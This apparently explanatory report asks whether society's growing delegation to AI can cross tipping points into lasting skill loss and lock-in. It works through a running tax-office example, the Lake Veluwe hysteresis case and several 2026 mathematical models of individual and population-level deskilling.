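# Tipping points and lock-in in society's delegation to AI

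## What is a tipping point, and how does it differ from steady decline?

People, companies and governments are handing a growing share of their work to AI systems, from drafting letters to choosing whose tax return to audit. Some researchers worry that a society which hands over enough of it could lose control of its own affairs. The loss might be steady, with each handover removing about as much control as the one before. Or there might be a tipping point, a level of delegation past which each loss of control leads to further losses, until society is in a condition it could not easily leave. The difference matters for practical decisions because a small additional handover near a tipping point could have large and lasting effects, whereas under steady decline it would do about as much harm as the one before.

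The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax office, is a good running example. It reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A tax-season post by GAO (2026) explains that some of the tools help pick returns for audit and others answer taxpayers' phone calls. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case” and a person will decide* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an IRS official described a pilot in which an AI agent works on possible fraud cases in their later stages and a person still decides.

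Suppose a tax office carries on like this for ten years. In year one, software ranks the returns and examiners choose among them. By year four, the software writes up the cases and examiners sign them. By year seven, most signatures take under a minute, and the office has stopped training new examiners because there is so little for them to do. In year ten, the last person who ever built a case from scratch retires. If the office ever lost the ability to go back, it probably did so before that retirement. The end of training in year seven may already have decided the matter, unless somebody noticed and restarted the courses in year eight.

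### Delegation, skill and control

Delegation here means handing a task or decision to an AI system instead of doing it oneself. A delegator is a person, firm or government that does this, and is early or late depending on how many others already delegate. Reliance is the share of a person's or group's tasks that they delegate, so an office that passes 60 of every 100 cases to AI has a reliance of 60%. Refusal means declining to delegate a task or, for an AI system, declining to take one over.

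Delegating to AI could erode unaided skill, which is how well someone performs a task without the AI. It could also lead to collective disempowerment, the loss of people's joint ability to steer their economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that this second loss could follow from AI progress in small steps.

Delegation, skill loss and disempowerment can easily occur separately. An examiner who lets AI check every return but still works ten a month by hand delegates a lot and keeps the skill. An agency can also lose skill without delegating any work to software, because experienced people leave. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). An inspector general said the cuts "resulted in the departure of many experienced employees" (quoted in Heckman,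 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*).

Evidence that people are losing a skill does not by itself show that they are losing control. People in a country could leave all map-reading to navigation software, forget how to do it themselves, and still vote their government out. Disempowerment can also happen without any loss of skill. A military coup can bring it about overnight, even among people who have delegated nothing to AI.

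### What a tipping point requires

*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compares how climate science, ecology and social science use the term, and gives the strictest recent definition. Under this definition, a tipping point must involve self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. A change that lacks any of these may be important, but it is not a tipping point in the strict sense.

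Self-reinforcing feedback is a loop in which a change causes more of the same change. What matters is its strength, which Abrams and colleagues express as the loop gain, g:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Here Δx(t) is the change in one round and Δx(t + 1) is the change it causes in the next. Say an office moves 1% of its caseload to AI. Its staff get less practice and become slower, so managers move more cases. With a gain of 0.8, the following rounds add 0.8%, 0.64%, 0.51% and so on, and the total approaches 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5%, five times the original step. With a gain of 1.1, the following rounds add 1.1%, 1.21%, 1.33% and so on. The total is about 16% after ten rounds and 57% after twenty, and it keeps growing until something lowers the gain, which must happen eventually because the office has a limited number of cases to move.

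The dividing line is a feedback gain of 1. At a gain of 0.95, an initial change of 1% grows to 20% and then settles, so a large response to a small push does not by itself show that a system has tipped.

At a real tax office, it is hard to tell whether the feedback loop speeds up delegation or slows it down. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to help offset the staff cuts. The cuts would then lead to more use of AI, which might justify further cuts. But GAO found that the same cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. This loss of skill is a stabilising feedback because it slows delegation.

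A threshold is the value of a condition, such as adoption or AI quality, at which tipping happens. It exists because the gain varies. A little more delegation may leave the gain well below 1 in an office with many experienced examiners but push it above 1 in an office with only three left. Abrams and colleagues add that the threshold is rarely a single number. Their example is the electric car, whose take-up depends on its price premium, charging points, battery range, what the neighbours drive, subsidies and the price of petrol. If petrol is expensive and subsidies are generous, sales may take off even where chargers are scarce. By the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have a universal threshold such as "60% reliance", because the figure would shift with the AI's price, its error rate and the number of trained people still around.

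Tipping can also depend on how fast a change happens. An ecosystem may adapt to a slow change but collapse under a fast one of the same size, which researchers call rate-induced tipping. Abrams and colleagues associate it with social systems in particular. For example, a tax office might manage to retrain its staff if it moved to AI over thirty years, but might fail to if it moved in three.

Persistence means that the system does not return to its earlier state on its own once the original pressure eases. Abrams and colleagues prefer "persistence" to "irreversibility" because persistence comes in degrees. A lost ice sheet will not regrow on any timescale that matters to human planning. Users of a messaging platform can leave if they coordinate, though a network effect holds them back. A network effect means that the value of a choice depends on how many others make it, and a messaging app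 is not worth much without one's friends on it. In society, persistence often takes the form of lock-in, a state that lasts because leaving it would take too much money, effort or coordination, even if most people would prefer a different state.

Put together, a tipping point is a level past which self-reinforcing feedback carries a system into a different state that is hard to leave.

### The lake that stayed cloudy

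Something like this happened in Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands. The water was clear at first, and underwater plants grew on the lake bed. Then phosphorus from sewage and farm run-off fed the growth of algae. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) traces what followed over some thirty years. The plants vanished in the late 1960s, at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and the water turned cloudy. In 1979 the inflow of phosphorus fell to about a third of its former level. The algae soon thinned out, but the water stayed cloudy. The plants came back only at phosphorus levels below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had disappeared, and the lake as a whole did not clear until 1996.

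Each state of the lake maintains itself. Plants keep the water clear by holding down the mud, competing with algae for nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that graze on algae. Once the plants are gone, the wind and a bottom-feeding fish called bream keep stirring up the mud, so too little light reaches the bed and new plants struggle to grow. Between 0.10 and 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus, the lake can therefore be in either state, depending on which it was in before. This is called bistability. Hysteresis means that conditions must be pushed back well past the tipping point before the old state returns, in this case from 0.20 to 0.10.

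A tax office could behave in the same way. Suppose it stops training examiners once AI can handle a case for a tenth of what a person costs. If the price of AI later doubled, the office would not go back to human examiners, because it would first have to hire them and find someone to teach them. The price might have to rise tenfold or more before the office switched back.

The comparison with the lake is imperfect, and the difference makes the human case look worse. Lake Veluwe recovered with outside help. The authorities cut the phosphorus and flushed the lake, and commercial fishing removed two thirds of the bream. An office that has lost its skills can likewise borrow teachers from another office. But a society that has lost its ability to act together would need that ability to recover it, and has no one outside to help.

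The lake evidence also has limits. Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone cannot formally prove cause and effect. Ecologists also disagree about how common such lakes are. Averages over several years from some 900 lakes in Denmark and North America look much more like a smooth response to nutrients than a jump between two states. Because this textbook example is open to dispute, claims about tipping points in whole societies deserve at least as much caution.

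For about a decade, Lake Veluwe was clear above the plant beds and cloudy in the deeper parts, rather than flipping all at once. Kéfi, Saade and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up our understanding of tipping points*, report that such differences between places tend to make the overall change more gradual, while parts that share one feedback and one threshold tend to tip together. Similarly, if offices differ in staff and software, each could tip into delegating to AI in a different year and national figures would change gradually, but if they all buy the same system for the same reasons, they could tip at once.

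A system can cross the threshold some time before it reaches its new state. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that ecosystems near a tipping point can change slowly, so quick action may still rescue one that is already moving toward another state. The imaginary tax office crosses the threshold in year seven and reaches its new state in year ten.

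### Fast is not the same as permanent

How fast a change happens is separate from whether it can be undone, though people often call any sudden change a "tipping point". Changes involving AI can be fast or slow, and either kind can be reversible or irreversible.

| | Reversible | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | An office moves its phone line to AI over a weekend. It moves back a month later, because its phone staff still work there. | An office dismisses all its examiners in one budget year and gives their cases to AI. Nobody remains to train replacements. |
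| Gradual | Staff let AI draft a few more of their letters each year. A rule that they write every tenth letter themselves restores the skill. | AI takes over each examiner's cases when that examiner retires. After thirty years nobody can teach the job. |

A case's position in the table doesn't determine whether it is a tipping point. The mass dismissal is abrupt and lasting, but a manager caused it directly, without any feedback. The retirements are steady decline. Each removes about as much skill as the last (except perhaps the final one) and none sets off the next, though the skill is still lost. If each departure made the job less attractive and hastened other departures, the same cell could contain a tipping point.

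The loss of an ice sheet feeds on itself and is irreversible, but it is not abrupt on human timescales, as Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) note in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the usual contrast in writing on AI risk, between a sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment. The two differ in speed, but both are supposed to end in a catastrophe, so showing that there is no tipping point would be less comforting than it sounds.

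### Is the term overused?

Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (2018), reviewed the definitions in use and found 23 distinct features among them, with no clear pattern by discipline. Kopp and colleagues doubt that a concept can offer much insight when it covers the collapse of an ocean current, the decay of social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. They note that later evidence has not clearly supported even the founding social example, the claim that white residents of American cities left a neighbourhood en masse once its non-white population passed a certain share. They also object that social changes which look sudden often have causes going back decades, and that talk of tipping makes these changes seem inevitable.

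The three-part definition answers the criticism that "tipping point" is a vague term, because some cases do not meet it. Abrams and colleagues find network feedback and lock-in in the spread of smartphones, but no sharp threshold, so smartphones do not qualify. Their co-authors include Milkoreit, a leading critic of loose uses of the term. They also partly answer the criticism that the term implies inevitability, by stressing that people, unlike lakes, can see a threshold coming and act to avoid it.

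Abrams and colleagues do not apply their own test evenly. They say electric cars show threshold behaviour because their sales follow an S-curve, in which sales start slowly, speed up and level off. Smartphone sales followed a similar curve. An S-curve can arise without any threshold, simply because buyers differ in how soon they want the product. Abrams and colleagues also propose treating tipping as a matter of degree, which is sensible for messy cases but brings back some of the vagueness their definition was meant to remove.

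They consider thresholds the weakest of the three properties in social systems. A claim that reliance on AI has a tipping point most needs evidence of a threshold, because feedbacks that would increase reliance are easy to think of and lock-in is common with every kind of office software. A model of AI reliance that includes only feedbacks and lock-in would also fit smartphones.

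## How can one person's reliance on AI become self-reinforcing?

Several models published in 2026 contain a threshold. The simplest of them concern one person and one tool, and they start from the same loop. For example, a tax examiner gets an AI system that drafts case reports better than she does, so she hands it some of her cases. She then writes fewer reports herself, and with less practice her drafting gets worse. The next time she compares her work with the AI's, the gap has widened, even though the AI has not improved, so she hands over more cases.

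These models cover skill and reliance only, not collective disempowerment.

The loop creates a tipping point only if its gain exceeds 1. The gain depends on how fast the examiner forgets and how strongly she reacts to the gap.

### Same skill, opposite outcomes

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the loop with two equations. Unaided skill, s, and reliance, p, both range from 0 to 1, where a skill of 1 is the best possible performance. The AI's skill, A, is constant.

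ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

The first equation gives the rate at which skill changes. The term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. People improve by doing the work themselves, and faster when they have more left to learn. The term Δps represents forgetting, which grows with reliance, and Δ sets its strength. The second equation gives the rate at which reliance changes. The person's error is (1 − s)² and the AI's is (1 − A)². Reliance rises when the person's error is larger than the AI's and falls when it is smaller, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

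Suppose first that a manager fixes the examiner's reliance, so that only the first equation matters. Whatever her starting point, her skill settles where learning balances forgetting, at (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp). With a decay strength of Δ = 2, her skill settles at 0.82 when reliance is 10%, 0.67 when it is 20% and 0.33 when it is 50%. This steady decline is reversible. If the manager later cuts her reliance from 50% to 20%, her skill climbs back from 0.33 to 0.67.

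Now let her decide for herself, going by results. There are two stable outcomes. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a saddle point, a balance that almost any disturbance upsets. It requires that her skill equal the AI's, so that she has no reason to change her reliance, and that her reliance be exactly where learning offsets forgetting:

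p = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − A + ΔA)

With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. With an AI skill of 0.8, it is 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.11. A boundary runs through the saddle point and separates the starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to no skill. The boundary never slopes downward as skill increases, so a skilled person can generally delegate more than a beginner before crossing it.

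Two examiners both have a skill of 0.5, the same as their AI. One delegates 25% of her cases and the other 40%. The first is below the one-third boundary, so she learns a little more than she forgets. Her skill rises slightly above the AI's, she notices that her own reports are better, and she delegates less. The second forgets a little more than she learns, falls behind the AI and delegates more. They end up at opposite extremes. If the office had bought an AI with a skill of 0.8 instead, the boundary at their skill level would have been at most 11%, and both would have lost the skill.

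Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, a better AI never raises the boundary and so never makes more starting positions safe. If the AI improves year by year, the boundary can move past someone who hasn't changed how she works.

As the AI's skill approaches 1, the boundary drops to zero. The model therefore has no tipping point when an AI is better than a person could become through practice. Everyone who delegates at all and decides based on results then ends up without the skill. The tipping point exists only when the AI is good enough that people are tempted to delegate, but a practiced person can still outperform it.

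### Better now, worse later

Huang and Vishnoi show why the examiner might not notice that delegation is harming her work. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who works alone has an error of 0.6², or 0.36. If she delegates 40% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, her error falls at once to 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.32. But she is on the wrong side of the boundary, so her error eventually settles at 0.25, the AI's own level, whereas with practice alone it would have shrunk towards zero.

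The model's equations imply that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse with it than she would have done without it. This is true even of people who recover their full skill, because using the AI slows their recovery, though for them the gap eventually closes. The advantage of using the AI is gone for good by the time the person would have reached the AI's level through practice alone. A better AI hides the loss for longer. For someone starting at a skill level of 0.4, that point takes about seven times as long to arrive with an AI at 0.8 as with one at 0.5.

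The theorem optimistically assumes that, without AI, everyone would gradually approach perfection and so eventually surpass the AI. If the AI is instead better than a person could ever become, someone who relies on it still loses their skill, but the quality of their work need not suffer unless the AI becomes unavailable.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where the person deciding how much AI to use foresees the skill loss perfectly. In some cases, output jumps when AI is introduced, stays above its old level for a time, and then falls below it. The decision-maker accepts the eventual loss because the gains come first. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) concludes that managers cannot use output figures to tell harmful uses of AI from beneficial ones, because output rises at first wherever adopting AI is worthwhile.

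### A tool that is always within reach

Huang and Vishnoi's examiner compares her work with the AI's. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, starts instead from how available the tool is, a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other new quantity is transparency, τ, the fraction of the tool's workings that a user can reconstruct in her own head. It is high for a map and low for satellite navigation, which announces the turns without revealing how it chose them. With Krakauer's baseline values, and s and p as before, the equations are:

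ds/dt = (1 − p)(τ − s) − 1.2ps

dp/dt = 3a × T(s) × (1 − p) − (1.1 − a)p

The temptation to use the tool, T(s), is close to 1 when skill, s, is well below 0.5 and close to 0 when it is well above 0.5. In this model, people start using the tool when it is available and their skill has declined, and they drop the habit when it is unavailable.

If the tool is fully transparent and its availability is 0.6, skill can settle at either 0.99 or 0.19, depending on how much the person learned before she started using the tool. Prior learning affects the outcome only when availability is between about 0.38 and 0.87. Below that range, even an untrained user becomes competent, because the tool is absent often enough to force some practice. Above it, even a well-trained user loses the skill. This produces hysteresis, as in Lake Veluwe, so someone who lost her skill above 0.87 regains it only when availability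 drops below 0.38.

Nobody has measured these thresholds. Krakauer chose the parameters that produce them, and availability has no unit. One of Krakauer's examples is an adult who learned arithmetic at school and can still do it decades later despite owning a calculator, which Krakauer explains by the high threshold for trained users. But most people now carry a calculator all day. The model fits the example if that counts as an availability of 0.8, but at 0.95 it predicts that the adult would lose the skill.

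Prior skill does not protect a person if the tool is opaque. When the tool's transparency, τ, is below 0.5, practice cannot raise anyone's skill to the level at which the temptation to delegate fades, so nobody who uses the tool can stay competent. Krakauer sets τ at 0.25 for satellite navigation and concludes that even an expert navigator who relies on it to find routes will lose her spatial memory.

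This conclusion is largely built into the learning term, (τ − s), which caps what people can learn even from the steps they perform themselves. According to this equation, a navigator with a skill of 0.9 who walked home from memory every day would get worse with practice until her skill fell to 0.25. Krakauer's simulations avoid this by starting every user at or below the tool's ceiling, so an expert begins with most of her skill already gone. Krakauer restricts the model to people who always work with tools, and the cap is plausible for someone who learns only from the tool. But an examiner who works ten cases a month by hand learns from those cases, no matter how little the software shows.

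Transparency also depends partly on the user. According to Krakauer, a language model builds people's skill when they reconstruct and verify its output, but erodes it when they accept its answers uncritically.

### Handing over the goal

Krakauer divides any task into memory (keeping track of things), operations (carrying out the steps) and policy (choosing the goal and the steps towards it). The equations cover the first two. Krakauer argues that policy can also pass to the tool if the person is unsure what the goal should be, and the tool is at least as good as the person at memory and operations and better at policy. The task then gets done fastest if the tool sets the goal, and the person becomes its instrument.

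A tax examiner might ask an AI to write up a case and later ask it which cases to open. If its choices bring in more tax than hers did, she has good reason to let it keep choosing. Eventually she spends her days fetching the documents it requests. Krakauer regards this change as irreversible. To take back her role, she would need to hold the AI's model of goals and methods in her own head, and that model is far too large.

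The weakest step is the rule that policy goes to whoever finishes soonest. Krakauer assumes this rule, with no equation for how people come to give up their goals and no data on whether they do. The rule also treats a goal as something to be discovered. That works for finding which tax return hides a fraud, but less well for deciding whether the tax office should pursue small traders or large companies, where a quicker answer is not obviously better.

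The claim of irreversibility also depends on the doubtful assumption that people must be able to do a tool's work before they can overrule it. Taxi passengers, for example, can redirect their drivers without knowing the streets. Krakauer's worry is more convincing when a person can no longer tell whether she got the outcome she wanted. Even then, one person's loss of agency differs from collective disempowerment, though Krakauer does extend the skill model to whole populations.

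### The case for smooth decay

*Brainrot* (2026) describes deskilling as a gradual process and a spectrum, with no fixed end point. On this view, a person loses a little skill with every task she delegates and regains a little with every task she does herself, and there is no threshold. The threshold models also produce this gradual change as a special case. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill decays smoothly when reliance is fixed. In Krakauer's, when a skill is hard enough to acquire and maintain, the two stable states merge and skill falls continuously as AI availability rises. Skill is then also lower at every level of availability than in the version with two stable states.

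Much of the disagreement is about whether people who get worse at a task delegate more of it. Huang and Vishnoi assume they do, and so does Krakauer. Caosun and Aral allow for both possibilities. Some AI is more useful to skilled workers, as when a veteran consultant knows what to ask and a beginner does not. A worker who loses skill then benefits less from the AI, uses it less and regains the skill, so workers with the same potential end up at the same level. Other AI replaces skill, so the least skilled workers benefit most from it and use it most. If it replaces skill strongly enough, workers split into two groups. In Caosun and Aral's numerical example, workers who start below a third of their potential lose the skill entirely, while those who start above that level develop it fully.

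Only data can show which kind of AI is more common, and the answer may differ from tool to tool. Caosun and Aral cite work by Sarkar which found that more experienced programmers accepted more of the suggestions made by AI agents, while less experienced programmers accepted more from autocompletion. If acceptance is a fair measure of reliance, the same profession could face a tipping point with one product but not with another.

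The "trap" in Caosun and Aral's title means that a worker is worse off over her career than if AI had never arrived, and it doesn't require a threshold. It happens when someone else decides how much AI she uses and cares less about her future skill than she does. In one example, a manager with a three-year horizon sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning ten years ahead would choose 14%. Her skill settles at 75% of her potential instead of 86%. If there is also a threshold, the manager's impatience raises it, so a worker who would have kept her skill can end up below it.

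A threshold can also come from the way people rebuild a skill. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) models the ability to explore unfamiliar problems. Battu assumes that people rebuild this ability faster the more of it they still have, because they can draw on mentors, routines and prior knowledge. With these increasing returns, a person can cross a tipping point even if her use of AI is fixed from outside, which cannot happen in Huang and Vishnoi's equations. If the returns diminish instead, recovery is smooth. If the AI helps people explore, for example by suggesting rival hypotheses for them to test, using it more strengthens the ability.

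With Battu's illustrative numbers, a person's ability would have to fall almost to zero before removing the AI no longer restored it (a form of hysteresis). The high-ability state disappears once AI use exceeds 58% of its maximum, but the equation implies that if the AI is then withdrawn completely, ability recovers unless it has already dropped below about 5% of its maximum.

Other work asserts a threshold with less support. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) also links capability and delegation through two equations, and warns that the loss of capability becomes irreversible past a critical point. It estimates the speed of that loss with the formula for steady exponential decay, which would give a figure even if there were no threshold. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites that model to support its own "surrender threshold",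 which it describes only in words. It adds a mechanism missing from the equations, "preference inversion", in which people come to prefer their dependence and no longer want the skill back. But it accepts that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. It argues that recovery still takes time, which a pilot or a doctor may not have when the AI fails.

Unaided skill would fall whether the decay is smooth or has a tipping point, so a fall alone cannot show which is happening. To tell them apart, Krakauer proposes making a tool steadily more available to a group of people, then steadily less available, and measuring their unaided skill at each step. If decay is smooth, skill at a given level of availability will be the same in both phases. If there is a tipping point, people who have crossed it will do worse at a given level when availability is falling than they did when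 it was rising.

The experimenters would have to wait long enough at each step, because slow relearning also produces a temporary gap. They would also have to let people choose how much to delegate. A study that assigned everyone a fixed amount of AI use would break the feedback loop that Huang and Vishnoi hold responsible for tipping, so it could find smooth decay even where ordinary users would tip.

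Krakauer lists the expected result of this experiment as a prediction still to be tested. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their boundary from records of people's work, but they illustrate the method with invented data. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) write in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that they know of no multi-year record of how sustained AI use affects human thinking.

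### Relaxing the assumptions

Huang and Vishnoi's basic model assumes that a person has one skill, learns nothing from the AI and does not foresee losing the skill. All three assumptions are unrealistic, so it matters whether the two outcomes depend on them.

One extension of the model gives the learner two skills that fade at different speeds. In simulations, there are still two outcomes, but the boundary between them is a surface instead of a line. The extension assumes that the learner delegates both skills together, so it doesn't cover an examiner who lets AI draft her reports but still decides every case herself. Users like her are probably more common. Jolakoski and colleagues separate reasoning from accumulated knowledge and get a wider range of results, most of which a single skill score would hide. In one of their scenarios, AI lowers reasoning by about 2 points from a starting score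 of 88 and raises knowledge by about 3 from 105. In others, both rise, both fall, or the stable state disappears abruptly.

If people also learn by studying what the AI produces, the bad outcome is milder because skill under full reliance settles at βA ÷ (β + Δ) instead of falling to zero. Here A is the AI's skill and β is the strength of learning from it. With Δ = 2 and A = 0.8, skill settles at 0.27 when β is 1 and at 0.64 when β is 8. There are still two outcomes, but for people who study the AI's output closely, the gap between them may be too small to matter much. Learning from the AI also pulls anyone more skilled than it down towards its level.

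Foresight makes the largest difference. Huang and Vishnoi represent it crudely, as a fixed penalty that the learner attaches to delegating. A penalty of 0.21 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 look like one with a skill of 0.5. This moves the saddle point from a reliance of 0.11 back to one third, so the threshold remains but is harder to cross. In Caosun and Aral's model, where people have complete foresight, they still split into two groups only if the AI replaces skill strongly enough. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) let people choose their effort, and find that more AI assistance reduces effort and therefore long-run skill. They get a split only when the AI is unreliable and people differ in how well they can judge its output. They report that most of their findings also hold for people who look ahead.

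So the prediction that heavy reliance lowers unaided skill is fairly robust, provided that the AI replaces practice. The prediction of a tipping point also requires either that people delegate considerably more as they get worse, or that a skill becomes harder to rebuild as it fades. The thresholds, such as one third or 0.87, depend on parameters that nobody has estimated from real users.

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who has foresight and controls her own use of AI never ends up worse off by her own judgment, even if her skill falls to zero, because she could have declined the AI and chose not to. Any harm from her choice falls on other people, such as colleagues she can no longer train.

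## How can skill loss tip a whole population?

When a tax examiner loses her skill by relying on AI, some colleagues notice that her results look good and copy her reliance on it, and new recruits have one fewer person to learn from. Links like these can make a population tip as a whole. Without them, people who differ in skill and habits would cross their personal tipping points at different times, and the group's average skill would decline fairly smoothly.

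In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) model a population whose members imitate each other. The bad outcome in their model is heavy AI use combined with low unaided skill. The model does not cover collective disempowerment, which would be a further step.

### Copying whoever does well

Everyone in the model does the same kind of task. At any moment, each person either works by hand or uses AI, and earns a payoff:

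Working by hand: s

Using AI: B − cx

Here s is the person's unaided skill, from 0 to 1, B is the benefit of AI, and x is the share of the population that uses it. A fully skilled person who works without AI therefore earns 1.

The term cx is the loss from crowding. AI systems tend to give different people similar answers, so AI-assisted work loses value as more of it appears. A job applicant with a polished letter from a chatbot stands out until half the other applicants send one too. With B = 0.6 and c = 0.25, the first person to use AI gains 0.6, but if everyone uses it, each gains only 0.35.

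The payoff for using AI does not depend on skill, so an expert and a beginner earn the same with it. Caosun and Aral found that this kind of AI, which replaces skill, can split workers into two groups.

Now and then, each person compares herself with someone picked at random and may switch to that person's way of working. She is slightly more likely to switch if the other person is doing better. In the main simulations, a person copies someone who earns 0.3 more than she does about 54% of the time, and someone who earns 0.3 less about 46% of the time. A few people also switch at random.

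Skill depends on practice. It rises towards 1 in people who work without AI and falls towards a floor in people who use it, at the same rate in both directions. If the floor is 0 and a share x of people use AI, average skill settles at 1 − x, or 0.7 when 30% of people use AI.

### When the population has two stable states

In the simplest version of the model, everyone who works by hand has the population's average skill. Once skills have settled, the advantage of AI over working by hand is

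(B − cx) − (1 − x) = B − 1 + (1 − c)x

Each additional AI user changes this advantage in two ways. She lowers average skill, which makes working by hand less rewarding, and adds to the crowding, which makes AI less rewarding. As more people use AI, it becomes more attractive if the effect on skill is larger, which here means that c is below 1, and less attractive if the effect of crowding is larger, which limits its spread. With c = 1.2 and B = 1.1, for example, about half the population ends up using AI, whatever the population's history.

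Skill loss can therefore create a tipping point only if its reinforcing effect outweighs crowding. It must do so by at least a small margin, because random switching blurs the difference between the two states. The balance also depends on how much skill AI users keep. With c = 0.25, there are no longer two stable states if people who use AI all the time retain at least 73% of full skill.

Suppose again that B is 0.6, c is 0.25 and AI users eventually lose all their skill. The advantage of AI is then −0.4 + 0.75x, which is zero when x is about 53%. If 45% of people use AI and skills have adjusted, working by hand is better and AI use dwindles. If 60% do, AI is better and nearly everyone ends up using it. Starting skill also matters, so two populations that start with the same share of AI users can end up with different shares.

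If AI slowly improves in a population that works by hand, AI use barely changes until its benefit B reaches about 0.925, when the population jumps to nearly universal AI use. If B then falls, people keep using AI until B drops to about 0.325, a loss of almost two thirds. Without random switching, the two thresholds would be 1 and 0.25. Random switching brings them closer together because a few people are always trying the less popular way of working.

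The payoffs imply that this jump makes people worse off. The average payoff falls from about 0.95 just before the jump to about 0.68 afterwards, when everyone earns B minus the full cost of crowding. Yet the population is locked in, because skill has declined without practice and nobody gains by going back to manual work on their own. A temporary boost to AI's benefit, such as a subsidy or a free trial, can have permanent effects if it lasts long enough to push the population over the boundary.

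A population can also tip from working by hand to partial, rather than total, reliance on AI if crowding is mild at first and rises steeply later. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, the crowding penalty is x² and B is 0.85. AI use then falls to zero if it starts below about 18%, and otherwise settles at about 82%.

### Why individual skill histories weaken the lock-in

The simple version gives everyone the average skill, so a woman who has never used AI becomes less skilled when her neighbours use it. Frigerio and colleagues remove this oddity by simulating 4,000 people who each gain or lose skill through their own choices. In their main example, the population now tips at a B of about 0.96 and returns at about 0.79. The width of the range of B with two stable states shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17.

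Suppose B is 0.7 and almost everyone uses AI, so AI users earn 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. In the simple version, the few people working by hand have the average skill, which is close to zero, so few people copy them. When people keep their own skills, those working by hand have had some practice. Their average skill in this example is about 0.5, so they earn more than the AI users, others copy them, and widespread AI use does not last. The upper threshold hardly moves, because when few people use AI, almost everyone works by hand, so the average skill of those who do is close to the population's.

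The size of this effect depends on how long people stick with a way of working compared with how fast skill fades. Frigerio and colleagues express this as a ratio:

ρ = 0.69 × (time a choice lasts) ÷ (half-life of an unpractised skill)

A choice lasts roughly as long as someone's present way of working predicts her later one. Suppose a skill loses half its strength in 60 days without practice. If people reconsider their use of AI every three days or so, ρ is about 0.03. Everyone has recently done some of each kind of work, so skills are nearly equal. If choices last 90 days, ρ is about 1.

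The reinforcing effect of skill loss is divided by 1 + ρ, so it weakens the longer people keep their choices. In the example, the effect is 1 when people switch constantly and 0.5 when ρ is 1, while the effect of crowding stays at 0.25. The two stable states disappear once ρ exceeds about 2.8, which corresponds to choices that last roughly eight months if the half-life is 60 days.

But the same persistence makes skills more unequal. The average gap in skill between people working by hand and AI users is ρ ÷ (1 + ρ), or 0.03 when ρ is 0.03 and 0.75 when ρ is 3. Frigerio and colleagues compare populations in which 40% use AI and average skill is about 0.6. When ρ is 0.03, nearly everyone is close to that average, but when ρ is 3, most people have either high skill or almost none. These runs use much stronger crowding, so that the population settles at a mixture of AI users and people working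 by hand instead of tipping.

Two tax offices with the same average skill can differ greatly. If every examiner has 60% of full skill, the office may have nobody who can handle a hard case alone. An office split between experts and novices still has people who can teach, but it depends on them.

The weaker lock-in depends on a questionable assumption about how people imitate each other. When B is 0.7, an AI user earning 0.45 may copy someone who earns 0.5 by hand. But she has lost her own skill, so her payoff drops to almost nothing until she relearns the work. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that the model's imitation rule ignores the imitator's skill, and that a different rule could change the results. If people compared their payoff from AI with what they could earn by hand at their current skill, those who had lost their skill would keep using AI until B fell close to 0.25. Persistence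 would then protect only people who still had their skill, and the return threshold of 0.79 would be far too high for everyone else, who would be trapped.

### More varied AI, harder return

Crowding discourages AI use more strongly when AI outputs are more similar. Frigerio and colleagues sort outputs into categories and assume that a piece of work loses value when a competitor's work falls into the same category. If human work is spread evenly across the categories, crowding is proportional to how concentrated AI work is in a few of them.

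Making AI outputs more varied therefore weakens the brake. When crowding falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the upper threshold falls only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the return threshold falls from 0.79 to 0.65. More varied AI would hardly hasten tipping, but it would make it harder to reverse. Variety may have benefits that this calculation leaves out, and Frigerio and colleagues do not conclude that AI should be repetitive.

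Crowding matters little for work whose value doesn't depend on originality, such as tax audit reports. If crowding were zero and everything else in the example stayed the same, the return threshold would be about 0.56. So routine office work may be more prone to lock-in than creative work, if AI actually replaces the skill involved.

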